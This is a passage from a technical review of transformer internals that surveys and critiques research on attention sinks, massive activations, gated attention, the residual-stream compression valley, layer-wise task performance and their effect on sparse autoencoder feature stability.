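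In all three designs, sinks remain about as common as before or become more common. The QKNorm model is the clearest example of sinks without massive activations, because its largest activation is below 100, the minimum that Sun, Chen and colleagues set for a massive activation. The largest activation in the model above it is 520, which may still count as massive. A massive vector that produces a fixed key therefore can't be the only way to form a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the DynamicTanh model still uses its first token as the sink, but they don't identify how.

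Across these designs, the largest activation poorly predicts the number of sinks. The gated model's largest activation is more than twice the QKNorm model's, but its sink ratio is about a tenth as high.

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had much less success with DynamicTanh in models with 2 billion parameters. Training worked only at the lowest of the four learning rates they tried, 0.0005, and ended with a loss of 2.22, compared with 1.96 for the standard model. But their standard model used a learning rate of 0.0043, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained at 0.0003. DynamicTanh may therefore be harmless only when the standard model is also trained at a low learning rate.

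#### Other parts of the design

Attention sinks also form without the feed-forward block that amplifies the first token's vector in Llama models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues first replaced the gated feed-forward design with the simpler one used in older transformers. Perplexity stayed at 10.1, the sink ratio rose to 69.3%, and the largest activation was 3,369. When they replaced all feed-forward blocks with more attention, perplexity rose to 10.8 and the sink ratio was 73.9%. Activations grew gradually to 637 instead of jumping in one block.

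The dimension of each head had a stronger effect on sinks. With 32 heads per layer, the sink ratio rose from 4.1% at dimension 8 to 27.9% at dimension 32 and 46.0% at dimension 128. Smaller heads also make the attention block smaller, so the researchers ran a second series with the number of heads times their dimension held constant. In that series, the ratio was 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 and 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256.

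They explain this geometrically. A sink's key has to differ enough from ordinary keys for queries to single it out, and a small head has little room for that difference. However, the sink ratio is the share of heads that have a sink, and the models differ in their number of heads. In the second series, 11.0% of 512 heads is about 56 sink heads per layer, while 52.1% of 16 is about 8. Models with many small heads therefore have more sink heads in total, but also far more heads without a sink.

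Two training changes also moved the sink ratio and the largest activation in opposite directions. Doubling the amount of training text raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and halved the largest activation, to 1,848. Removing weight decay lowered the sink ratio to 33.8% and more than tripled the largest activation, to 12,275.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest using the sink ratio as a sign of healthy training, because badly chosen learning rates usually lowered it. But it is not reliable, since keeping the learning rate constant instead of reducing it towards the end raised the sink ratio to 56.8% and worsened perplexity to 10.7.

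### Massive activations with few sinks

The opposite separation came from changing which positions counted towards the training loss. A standard model has to predict the next token at every position, including those near the start, where it can see little text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues left out the early positions in some runs:

| Positions that count | perplexity | sink ratio | largest activation |
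|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When the loss started at position 1,024, the largest activation grew tenfold and the sink ratio fell to 13.0%. The normalisation results showed the opposite pattern, many sinks without massive activations, so each can occur largely without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks develop mainly through training on short contexts, which fits their view that sinks bias heads towards nearby tokens.

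However, they always measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, so a model whose loss started at position 1,024 was never trained to predict at the positions they tested. Its heads might still use a sink later in the text, where the model was trained to predict. If massive activations still supported those later sinks, that would help explain why they remained. Until someone measures sinks beyond position 1,024 in these models, the evidence for massive activations without sinks is weaker than the evidence for sinks without massive activations.

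### Gated attention

A gate gives a head a direct way to output almost nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 versions and had the best results with a gate placed right after the weighted sum of values:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ holds the head's outputs, $X$ holds the normalised token vectors that enter the block, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Each output value is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token's vector.

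The gate reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% on average across all layers, and from 83% to 4% in one layer. It also improved prediction. In a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding the same number of parameters as extra attention heads instead lowered it only to 5.95. A much smaller gate, with one number per head, lowered it to 5.79.

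A higher learning rate also harmed gated models less. Qiu, Wang and colleagues doubled the learning rate for a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20 in the standard version, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 in the gated version.

These gains don't show that sinks are harmful. Without a gate, a head's value and output matrices combine into a single linear map. The gate adds a nonlinear step between them, which lets the head compute more kinds of function and might help even in a model without sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues consider this one of the two main reasons for the improvement. The other reason they give is that many gate values are close to zero, so the gate filters out content that the current token doesn't need.

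#### The gate has to respond to the text

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested which kinds of gate can replace a sink:

| Gate | sink ratio | largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| depends on the current vector, one per channel | 4.5% | 202 |
| depends on the current vector, one per head | 6.4% | 186 |
| depends on the current vector, one per token | 31.2% | 316 |
| learned but the same for every input, one per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 |
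| depends only on position | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| depends only on the token's starting vector | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 throughout. Sinks nearly disappeared only when the gates responded to the current context and differed between heads. A single gate per token can't turn off one head while another remains active, so heads still need sinks. That gate did remove most of the massive activation, which makes this another case where sinks remained without most of the massive activation.

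*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) points out a similar result from Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in which a gate shared by all heads reduced massive activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. In Rizwan and colleagues' own models of only about a million parameters, gating did not have its published effect. Changing the training objective while keeping the same architecture removed almost all of the sink. Gating may need larger models to work, but these experiments can't show how large.

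Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate, and Rizwan and colleagues report that the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 uses it in 24 of its 93 layers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found relatively weak sinks in Qwen3-Next and a largest activation of 38.5. An earlier Qwen model with 235 billion parameters has activations above 1,000.

The gate may not be the only cause of this difference. Many of Qwen3-Next's layers also use linear attention, which replaces softmax with a running state of fixed size. In Qiu, Huang and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models, linear attention alone reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to 510.

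### How the gate weakens a sink

Kim and colleagues examined how a sink affects the attention output and what the gate does to it. A head's output matrix is $Y = AV$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the values. If the values point evenly in all directions, the expected similarities between the tokens' outputs are proportional to

$$AA^\top = \sum_j a_j a_j^\top$$

where $a_j$ is column $j$ of $A$, the attention that token $j$ receives. Each column contributes one direction in the space of tokens, with a strength equal to its squared length.

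Suppose a text has 512 tokens, and every token after the first puts 80% of its attention on the first and spreads the rest evenly over the others it can see. The first column of the attention matrix then has a squared length of about 328, while no other column's exceeds 0.07. The sink therefore produces one dominant pattern across the outputs. The value vectors in trained models don't point evenly in all directions, but Kim and colleagues found that this pattern was still far stronger than chance.

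They proved that the gate can only shrink such a pattern, since every gate value is between 0 and 1. The same is true of any pattern, so the theorem doesn't explain why sinks should shrink more than others. In a gated Qwen model with 1 billion parameters, the gate kept about 4.7% of the energy in patterns closely aligned with sinks and 4.4% in those least aligned with them. The sink-aligned patterns shrank more only after the researchers rescaled every channel to the same variance, when they kept 74% of their strength, compared with 94.5% for the others.

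Kim and colleagues also trained two versions of Pythia 410M on 15 billion tokens, one with the gate and one without. These are averages over layers on texts of 512 tokens:

| | standard | gated |
|---|---|---|
| attention on the first token | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| largest activation in the residual stream | 320 | 67 |
| effective rank of the attention output | 89 | 153 |
| gradient at the first token's value, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |

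Training uses gradients to adjust values. Because many later tokens attend to the sink, their gradients add up at its value vector. The gate weakens each of these gradients, even if the attention weights stay the same.

Kim and colleagues build on an earlier proposal that massive activations develop in response to this accumulated signal. If so, the sink helps to produce the massive activation during training, although in a finished Llama model the massive activation supports the sink. The results are consistent with this account, but they can't establish the order in which sinks, gradients and massive activations arise, because the gate weakens all three together. The long-context models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues have huge activations but few measured sinks, which would be hard to explain this way unless those models have sinks later in the text.

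The gate weakens sinks but doesn't necessarily move them. Kim and colleagues inserted an end-of-text token into ordinary passages. The token was the strongest sink in 88–95% of tests without a gate and 71–99% with one, but it received 2.8 to 5.4 times less attention in the gated model.

### Large values as a way to rescale the rest

Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that extreme values are useful because they let normalisation control the size of everything else. In softmax, more weight on a sink means less for all other tokens. They propose that RMSNorm similarly allows an extreme value in a single token's vector to control the size of the vector's other values.

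Suppose a vector has 4,096 values, all equal to 1. RMSNorm leaves them unchanged. If one value grows to 640, RMSNorm divides every value by about 10, so the others shrink to about 0.1. The large value is still about 64 after this step, but multiplying it by the learned scale can remove most of it. In one of their models, the channel with the persistently largest values had a learned scale as low as 0.004, which would reduce 64 to about 0.25. The large value would then have weakened the other values without contributing much to the output.

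The values that best fit this description are large in one channel at nearly every token. They resemble the outlier features that researchers had already distinguished from massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues call them residual sinks and found them even in Qwen3-Next, which has no massive activations.

They tested the argument in models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens:

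| Change | largest activation | loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| cap values at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| cap values at 100 | – | training failed |
| gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| gated attention, cap values at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| gated attention and gated normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

Capping the values at 100 made training fail, but with gated attention, training still worked with a cap of 10. Adding a second gate after each normalisation step reduced large values further and gave the lowest loss of the six. In a larger, 24-billion-parameter model, the second gate raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8.

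The failures under a cap show that this design needs large values to train stably. The gated models show that another mechanism can do the job of these values. This fits the finding that some designs suppress massive activations without hurting the model, because the extra normalisation in those designs may also do part of that job. Qiu, Huang and colleagues do not explain why a model needs to rescale its vectors.

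#### The built-in sink of GPT OSS

Qiu, Huang and colleagues write that the learned number in the softmax denominator of OpenAI's GPT OSS models removes both sinks and massive activations from the text's own tokens. But in the caption to their comparison of four models, including GPT OSS, they write that the first token dominates the attention in all four to varying degrees.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also measured a massive BOS vector and intermittent BOS sinks in these models, so a built-in sink doesn't reliably eliminate sinks at the BOS token.

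This seems to conflict with the small models of Gu and colleagues, in which the sink moved entirely to a learned key. A possible reason is that a learned key's score depends on the query and so can vary between tokens, while the extra number in GPT OSS is the same for every token. Xiao and colleagues' model with a constant 1 in the denominator also continued to rely on its first few tokens. But GPT OSS differs from the small models in size and training too, and no one has compared the two kinds of built-in sink at the same scale.

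### Compression when massive activations are gone

If a very long BOS vector causes the compression valley, training a model without massive activations should largely remove the valley. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained such models but did not report their entropy.

The compression theorem gives an upper limit on the entropy, which can be roughly estimated from the size of the largest activation. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the largest activation makes up nearly all of the first token's vector. Suppose also that the other tokens' vectors are at right angles to the first and have a length of about 13, the estimated length of the ordinary part of the first token's vector in Llama 2 7B. If the largest activation is 3,818, the entropy can be at most 0.02 bits. If it is 92, as in the QKNorm model, the limit is 5.3 bits, out of a possible 6.6. The entropy could still be low in that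 case if the other tokens' vectors had become alike.

The gating results don't settle the question. The effective rank in Pythia 410M rose from 89 to 153, but Kim and colleagues computed it from the attention output, after centring and rescaling each channel, while the valley is in the residual stream. The standard model's effective rank of 89 corresponds to about 6.5 bits, so its attention output wasn't compressed the way the residual stream is. The gate greatly reduces the largest values in the residual stream, which makes a shallower valley likely, but the measurements there don't include entropy.

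The Softpick results are another reason not to infer compression from sinks. In the model trained with Softpick, the eight most-attended tokens received 24 times less attention, but the strongest pattern in the attention output was only about 11% weaker relative to the level expected from noise.

#### A model that avoids the valley

Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, measured the entropy of the residual stream in a model with wide layers at both ends and narrow ones in between. The narrowest layer comes three quarters of the way through and is 30% as wide as a layer in the standard model. Each layer reads and updates only part of the residual stream, and the remaining channels stay unchanged until a wider layer uses them again.

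In the standard 2-billion-parameter model, entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers. In the variable-width model, it fell in the early layers but did not collapse, and it stayed higher through the narrow layers and to the end. The variable-width model also predicted text slightly better, with a loss of 2.726 instead of 2.751, and used 2.5% less computation in training. At least at this size, a model therefore does not need a deep valley to predict the next token well.

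The result doesn't show what prevented the collapse. Wu and colleagues computed entropy over the whole residual stream, including channels that the narrow layers leave unchanged. Those channels still hold varied content from earlier layers, which could raise the entropy. But a vector as dominant as the standard model's would have brought the entropy close to zero regardless of that content, so the variable-width model probably has no such vector. The main experiments did not measure massive activations or sinks directly, and the model could still have sinks, as the QKNorm and DynamicTanh models do.

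Kim and colleagues offer indirect evidence about how massive activations affect the information in the middle layers. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the next token from the residual stream of Qwen models with and without the gate. At first, the probes did far worse on layers 8 to 28 of the standard model, which contain massive activations. After the researchers rescaled each channel and trained the probes for longer, the probes did about equally well on both models at every depth. The information was available in both, but the difference in scale had made the probes hard to train.

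The most direct test would be to measure prompt entropy at every layer of the QKNorm and DynamicTanh models, with and without the first token. Both models keep their sinks, so a missing valley would show that sinks alone don't compress the residual stream. If a valley remained without the first token, the ordinary tokens would have to be causing it.

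## Which tasks each depth serves best, and the three-phase account

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the compression valley has a function. They divide a language model's layers into three phases, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. Early layers spread information between tokens, middle layers stop the mixing and work on compressed vectors, and late layers prepare the next-token prediction. Massive activations mark the boundaries between phases. If this is right, it would explain why some tasks work best with vectors from the middle of a model while others need all its layers.

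### The three phases

| Phase | Depth | Attention | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| mix | 0–20% | spread over many tokens | no massive activations yet |
| compress | 20–85% | largely on the sink | massive BOS vector, low entropy |
| refine | 85–100% | on the current token, the previous one or a few others | vector lengths even out, entropy recovers |

The first phase varies in length and takes up only the first layer in some models.

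To measure mixing, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the entropy of each row of a head's attention matrix, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the text:

$$\text{mixing score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(A_{t,:}), \qquad H(A_{t,:}) = -\sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\log A_{tj}$$

They report scores between 0 and 1, so they presumably divide each row's entropy by its maximum, although they leave this step out of their formula. Without it, a score of 0.7 would mean attention was spread over only about two tokens. After the division, a token that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens scores 1, and one that puts 80% on BOS and divides the rest evenly among the other 99 scores 0.31.

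In the tested models, the score starts at 0.7 to 0.75 and drops to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. A head scores zero if it attends only to BOS, but also if it attends only to the previous token, so a low score alone doesn't show that sinks are the cause. The sink rate rises at the same layers, which is evidence that sinks cause the drop. Later the sinks weaken, but the score stays low because many heads switch to the current or previous token. Bloom 1.7B, the only one of these models without rotary position embedding, instead returns to broad mixing in its last layers.

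The phases also respond differently to the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ranked 20,000 educational web texts by sink strength and compared the top of the ranking with the bottom. In Pythia 410M, the early layers mixed about equally for both groups, but the middle and last layers behaved differently.

The boundary at 85% is less sharp than the one at the start. Ordinary tokens' vectors begin to lengthen at 40–60% of depth, and the BOS vector goes from more than a thousand times their length to less than ten times by the end. In the six models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked, late blocks begin to cancel the massive activations only at 94–99% of depth. The third phase therefore begins with the gradual growth of the other tokens' vectors, before the massive activations are removed.

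### Reading a middle layer

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, passes a vector from a middle layer straight to the unembedding, the model's last matrix. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if nothing more were added to the residual stream. A layer can do badly under the logit lens just because it stores information in a form the unembedding can't use. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this with a separate learned linear conversion, plus an offset, for each layer.

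A linear probe learns from labelled examples while the model stays fixed, so it can find information that the model has not yet turned into a prediction. Embedding tasks also use the model's vectors directly. They represent each text by a single vector, often the average of its token vectors, and use it to search, group or classify texts.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied these methods to every layer of several models:

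| Test | Result by depth |
|---|---|
| perplexity on WikiText-2, logit lens | above 10,000 in early layers, 10–25 at the end |
| multiple-choice questions, logit lens | flat until 40–60% of depth in the larger models, then a steep rise |
| multiple-choice questions and sentiment, linear probes | peak in the middle layers |
| 32 embedding tasks | peak at 25–75% of depth, 10–20% above early and late layers |

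Neither perplexity nor multiple-choice accuracy improved much in the first half of the network, and in several models perplexity improved fastest in the last phase. Giving the models five worked examples raised their final accuracy but did not change the layer at which accuracy began to rise. The tuned lens gave much the same curves in the three models tested.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that classification and search benefit from compressed vectors, which keep the main features of a text and drop irrelevant detail. Predicting the next token, they argue, requires the detail that comes back once entropy recovers.

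The lens tests and the probe tests use the same multiple-choice questions. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers and then declines, while logit-lens accuracy is still rising. Because the questions are the same, the difference must come from how the researchers read the vectors. A probe is trained on the correct answers, whereas a lens shows only the model's own prediction. These curves are good evidence that useful features appear well before the model turns them into an answer, but that could happen without compression.

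The probe curves may also partly reflect vector length. Each probe was trained for one pass through the data at the same learning rate, and the gated-attention experiments showed that differences in scale can make briefly trained probes look worse on some layers.

### Does compression produce the middle peak?

The second phase covers 65% of the network, so a peak at a random depth would fall inside it about two times in three. The peaks of five models would all fall inside it by chance about 12% of the time. We would also expect a middle peak for simpler reasons, because the first layers have done little to combine words into meanings and the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

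The embedding results of Skean and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt. They compared the layers of several kinds of model on 32 tasks, which included classification, clustering and reranking search results. The best intermediate layer beat the last by 2% to 16% on average, and it was often near the middle. This was also true of BERT and Mamba, which have no deep compression valley, so the middle layers can do best without one.

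The image models fit the compression account better. Accuracy rose towards the last layers in the four models without an entropy valley, but peaked in the middle layers in AIM, the only one with a valley. However, AIM's training could produce both the valley and the peak without one causing the other, with the last layers specialising in predicting the next image patch, as a language model's last layers do for the next token.

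Correlations between entropy and performance are also inconclusive. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier study of the same question, reports a correlation of −0.43 between intermediate-layer entropy and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in Llama 3 8B. The correlation is negative, as the compression account requires, but it explains only about 18% of the variance.

Even within one model, the best layer for embeddings also depends on how the token vectors are combined into one vector for the text. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested 25 mostly small models on 13 datasets in *Reading Between the Layers*. When they averaged over all tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61.1% of runs. When they took only the special token that represents the whole text in BERT-style models, the best layer was in the last third in 66.8% of runs.

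Batra and colleagues also tried to choose a good layer without labelled examples. Across 383 tests of BERT-style models, the best possible choice of layer beat the last layer by 3.0 percentage points. Choosing by entropy alone did 0.3 points worse than the last layer, and choosing by intrinsic dimension did 0.9 points worse. A formula that combined several geometric measures with a mild preference for late-middle layers gained 1.2 points. These models lack the deep valley, so the result doesn't test the three phases directly, but it shows that entropy is a poor general guide to a layer's usefulness.

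### Weak results near the entropy minimum

The results in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* count against the idea that compression helps with meaning. If it did, the most compressed layers should do best on tasks that depend on meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text embeddings, and found nearly the opposite.

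One test used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared most of the original's words but meant something else. A layer passed if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor's. The success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered when vectors were averaged over all tokens, but it stayed flat or rose slowly through those layers when only the last token's vector was used. Instruction-tuned models did better than their base models only in the second half of the network.

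Wording and meaning were both hard to read from the middle layers, so the loss of wording did not come with a gain in meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues trained probes to identify the token at each position from its vector, and the probes did worst around the middle of the network. On MTEB, the benchmark from which Skean's and Queipo-de-Llano's groups took their 32 tasks, scores for classification, search and sentence similarity rose at first, dipped in the middle and recovered later. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the very last. The dip, at 40–60% of depth, coincided with the entropy minimum and the start of the recovery.

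Some of the disagreement with Skean's group may come from the choice of tasks. Two of the three kinds of task in the older study, clustering and reranking, showed no dip in the new one. But both studies include classification, so the choice of tasks can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also used different models.

The massive activation may cause some of the dip, because the averages include the first token. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector has an estimated length of about 2,970, and the others about 13. If two unrelated 100-token texts share the same first vector, and all the other vectors are at right angles to it and to each other, the two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.998. The ordinary tokens still determine which texts are closest, but only through tiny differences, which also depend on the number of tokens. This could favour a distractor that copies the original's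 wording and length over a paraphrase that doesn't. Leaving the first token out of the averages would be an easy way to test this.

That can't explain the probes for token identity, which use one token's vector at a time. It also doesn't fit KaLM, an embedding model built from Gemma 3 in which every token can attend to every other. KaLM shows a similar dip even though its entropy stays roughly constant across depth, so an entropy valley can't be what weakens its middle layers.

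Work with Evo, a DNA model, gives a further hint that the most compressed layers aren't the best ones to use. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* takes its vectors from Evo's layer 10, just before compression sets in at layer 11. But that layer was chosen partly for its geometry and numerical stability, so the choice is not independent evidence about task performance.

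### Compressing a question, then comparing the answers

In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) studied how a model processes a multiple-choice question. At each layer, he subtracted the average token vector and computed the covariance between every pair of token positions. He calls the resulting table a token covariance map. It shows how strongly the vectors for one answer option vary with those for another option or for the question. He used the map's effective rank to track compression across the layers.

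The main study covered 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families and 12 sets of questions, giving 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. In 99.97% of these combinations, effective rank reached its minimum between the first and last sampled layers and then rose again. In the late layers, the map developed patterns that followed the answer options and depended on the kind of question. Eliasof concludes that models first compress the prompt and then compare the options.

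Accuracy read from the intermediate layers also peaked late. In Qwen2.5 7B, it peaked at 74% of depth, while effective rank was lowest at 11%. Effective rank also reached its minimum before accuracy peaked in Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B. This agrees with the multiple-choice curves of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, in which accuracy rises long after compression begins.

The minimum in Qwen2.5 7B falls at the output of the fourth of its 28 layers, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw its massive activations first appear. This suggests that the bottleneck is largely the massive vector, though the match may not be exact because Eliasof sampled only some of the layers in this test. Two of his controls fit this reading. The compressed layers were almost exactly the same whether the instructions asked the model to choose an answer or to inspect the text. At the bottleneck, feed-forward blocks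 lowered the effective rank while attention raised it.

Eliasof repeated the measurement after rescaling every vector to the same length, and the minimum still fell between the two ends in 91% of cases. But he subtracted the average before rescaling, which can itself make the ordinary tokens look alike. In the example with 100 tokens, the first token gives the average a length of about 30, so subtracting it adds a component of that length in the same direction to every ordinary vector. After rescaling, about 84% of each ordinary vector's squared length lies along the first token's direction, even though the tokens had nothing in common before.

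#### Perturbing the bottleneck

Eliasof then tested whether the compressed layers matter for the later comparison. He kept only the strongest 25% or 50% of the directions in token space at a chosen layer, then let the model continue. He tested Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of questions, with 200 prompts for each model on each set, and used random changes of the same size as controls.

Keeping only 25% of the directions at the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 10.5) and reduced the ratio of between-option to within-option covariance by 0.12. But the effect on accuracy exceeded that of every control in only 2 of 12 settings, and random noise of the same size disrupted the comparison between options at least as much. In tests of more layers, the greatest disruption came within one layer of the bottleneck in only 1 of 12 settings and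 often came a few layers later, so the experiment doesn't show that the bottleneck is special.

The procedure also doesn't test whether models need compression, because it makes the vectors more compressed by keeping the dominant directions and discarding the weak ones. The fall in accuracy suggests that the model needs some of the small differences between tokens that remain in the compressed layers.

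A second experiment supports this more directly. Eliasof ran a copy of each prompt with one answer option replaced by another of the same length in tokens, then copied the replacement's vectors into the original run at the bottleneck. On held-out examples, the replacement became the model's top choice 9.9% of the time, though the confidence interval is wide (3.3% to 18.1%). In 70 of 72 comparisons, the replacement gained more support than it did under the control changes. So the vectors for a single option still hold information that affects the choice, even where the effective rank of the whole prompt is lowest.

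### Other ways to divide the network

Other researchers have divided models into stages without using massive activations. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones. With no retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers coped better. From this and other tests on eight models, they proposed four stages:

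1. The first layers combine tokens with their neighbours.
2. The following layers build up features of the task and of the things the text mentions.
3. From about halfway, the vectors move towards the form that the unembedding uses for predictions.
4. The last layer removes features that would only add noise to the prediction.

Lad and colleagues' first and last stages resemble the mixing and refinement phases. The two accounts differ mainly in the middle, where Lad and colleagues see a transition at half depth and the three-phase account has one long phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' multiple-choice curves also turn upwards at about half depth. These researchers suggest that the feed-forward blocks need time to process the compressed signal, but they don't count this as a new phase because no massive activation appears or disappears there. So the phase boundaries match the massive activations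 partly because the researchers used those activations to define them, and the clearest change in performance falls in the middle of a phase.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also place a change near the middle. Layers before it do work that helps with later tokens as well as the current one, while layers after it mostly adjust the prediction at the current token. They conclude that deeper models use their extra layers poorly, to refine probabilities instead of carrying out new kinds of computation. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same underuse in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for step-by-step reasoning, but notes that measures of effective depth need better validation.

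Idle attention heads could account for some of this underuse, since a head that attends only to a sink does little for later tokens. But sinks are already strong well before half depth in most models, so they don't explain why the change happens at that depth.

### A direct test

The best test of whether compression shapes these curves would be to train two models on the same data, one standard and one without massive activations, and run the same tasks at every layer of both. This is feasible because changes to the normalisation can already remove most massive activations without hurting prediction. If performance on the embedding tasks still peaked in the middle layers without a valley, compression could not be the reason. If the peak moved or flattened, and the two models predicted text equally well, the account would have its first strong support. Scoring the embedding tasks with and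 without the first token would also separate the effect of that token's long vector from the effect of any change in the others.

The closest result so far comes from the variable-width model of Wu and colleagues, which has narrow layers in its later middle and avoids the collapse in entropy. Through much of its depth, it assigned the correct next token a higher probability than the standard model did. This fits the idea that a compressed residual stream delays prediction. But the narrow layers could also have caused predictions to form earlier, and next-token probabilities can't show whether the middle peak in embedding tasks would remain without the valley.

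## What massive activations and sinks do to interpretability tools

One very long vector can distort an average or a briefly trained probe, and it also causes errors in other tools for reading a model's internals. The best-documented case is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope each feature will represent something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

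Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on residual-stream vectors from the middle layers of ten models, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Apart from a learned offset, the autoencoder reconstructs a vector $x$ as

$$\hat x = \mu + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector, each feature direction $d_j$ has length 1, and the coefficients $z_j$ are zero or positive. The autoencoder has four times as many features as $x$ has numbers, but a rule called TopK allows at most 64 nonzero coefficients per token. Training makes the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ as small as possible.

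### Important features that don't recur

To find out which features matter, researchers often set one feature's coefficient to zero, pass the altered reconstruction to the rest of the model, and measure how much the loss rises. Delisle and Tan ranked features this way, then trained a second autoencoder from a different random start and checked whether it had a matching feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

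In seven of the ten models, the 50 most important features recurred across runs less often than features in general, although we would expect them to recur most reliably. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The unstable features point partly along the residual stream's strongest direction, which massive activations create. Each autoencoder had 38 to 106 of these features, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of them recurred. In the worst-affected models, they filled the top of the ranking.

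### Why one direction has no unique decomposition

Suppose that every vector is a multiple of one unit direction, $x = a v$ with $a > 0$. A single feature along $v$ reconstructs it perfectly. So do two features that lean away from $v$ in opposite directions:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-) = a v$$

Here $u$ is any unit direction perpendicular to $v$, and $\theta$ is any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The parts along $u$ cancel. Every choice of $u$ and $\theta$ gives zero error with two coefficients, far below the limit of 64, so the training objective does not favor any of them. If two runs choose perpendicular directions for $u$ and $\theta$ is 80 degrees, a feature from one run has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with a feature from the other.

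In the same example, these features look so important because deleting one leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. At 80 degrees, deleting one feature gives a squared error of $8.3a^2$, while deleting both, which removes the whole signal, gives only $a^2$. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and two Pythia models, removing just the sideways part of each top feature reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from deletion. The ranking therefore largely measures how much a deletion disrupts cancellation inside the autoencoder.

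The example leaves out everything else a real vector contains, so Delisle and Tan also tested the explanation in training. Two features at 80 degrees to $v$ need coefficients that add up to $5.8a$, but a single feature along $v$ needs only $a$. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients should therefore favour the single feature. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%.

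The penalty didn't work quite as the example suggests, though. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The autoencoder kept splitting the direction, but different runs now mostly split it the same way.

The instability also depends on what replaces a deleted feature. When Delisle and Tan swapped a feature's positive coefficients for other positive values it normally takes, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any correction, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia 1.4B. Setting coefficients to zero therefore causes much of the problem in GPT-2, but a different replacement doesn't solve it in every model.

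### A reconstruction score that hides most of the error

The usual measure of an autoencoder's accuracy is the share of variance that it fails to explain. Let $w$ be the strongest direction's share of the variance, $e_1$ the unexplained fraction along that direction, and $e_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained fraction in all the other directions. The reported figure is their weighted average:

$$e_{\text{total}} = w\,e_1 + (1-w)\,e_{\text{rest}}$$

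Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $e_1$ is close to zero and

$$\frac{e_{\text{rest}}}{e_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

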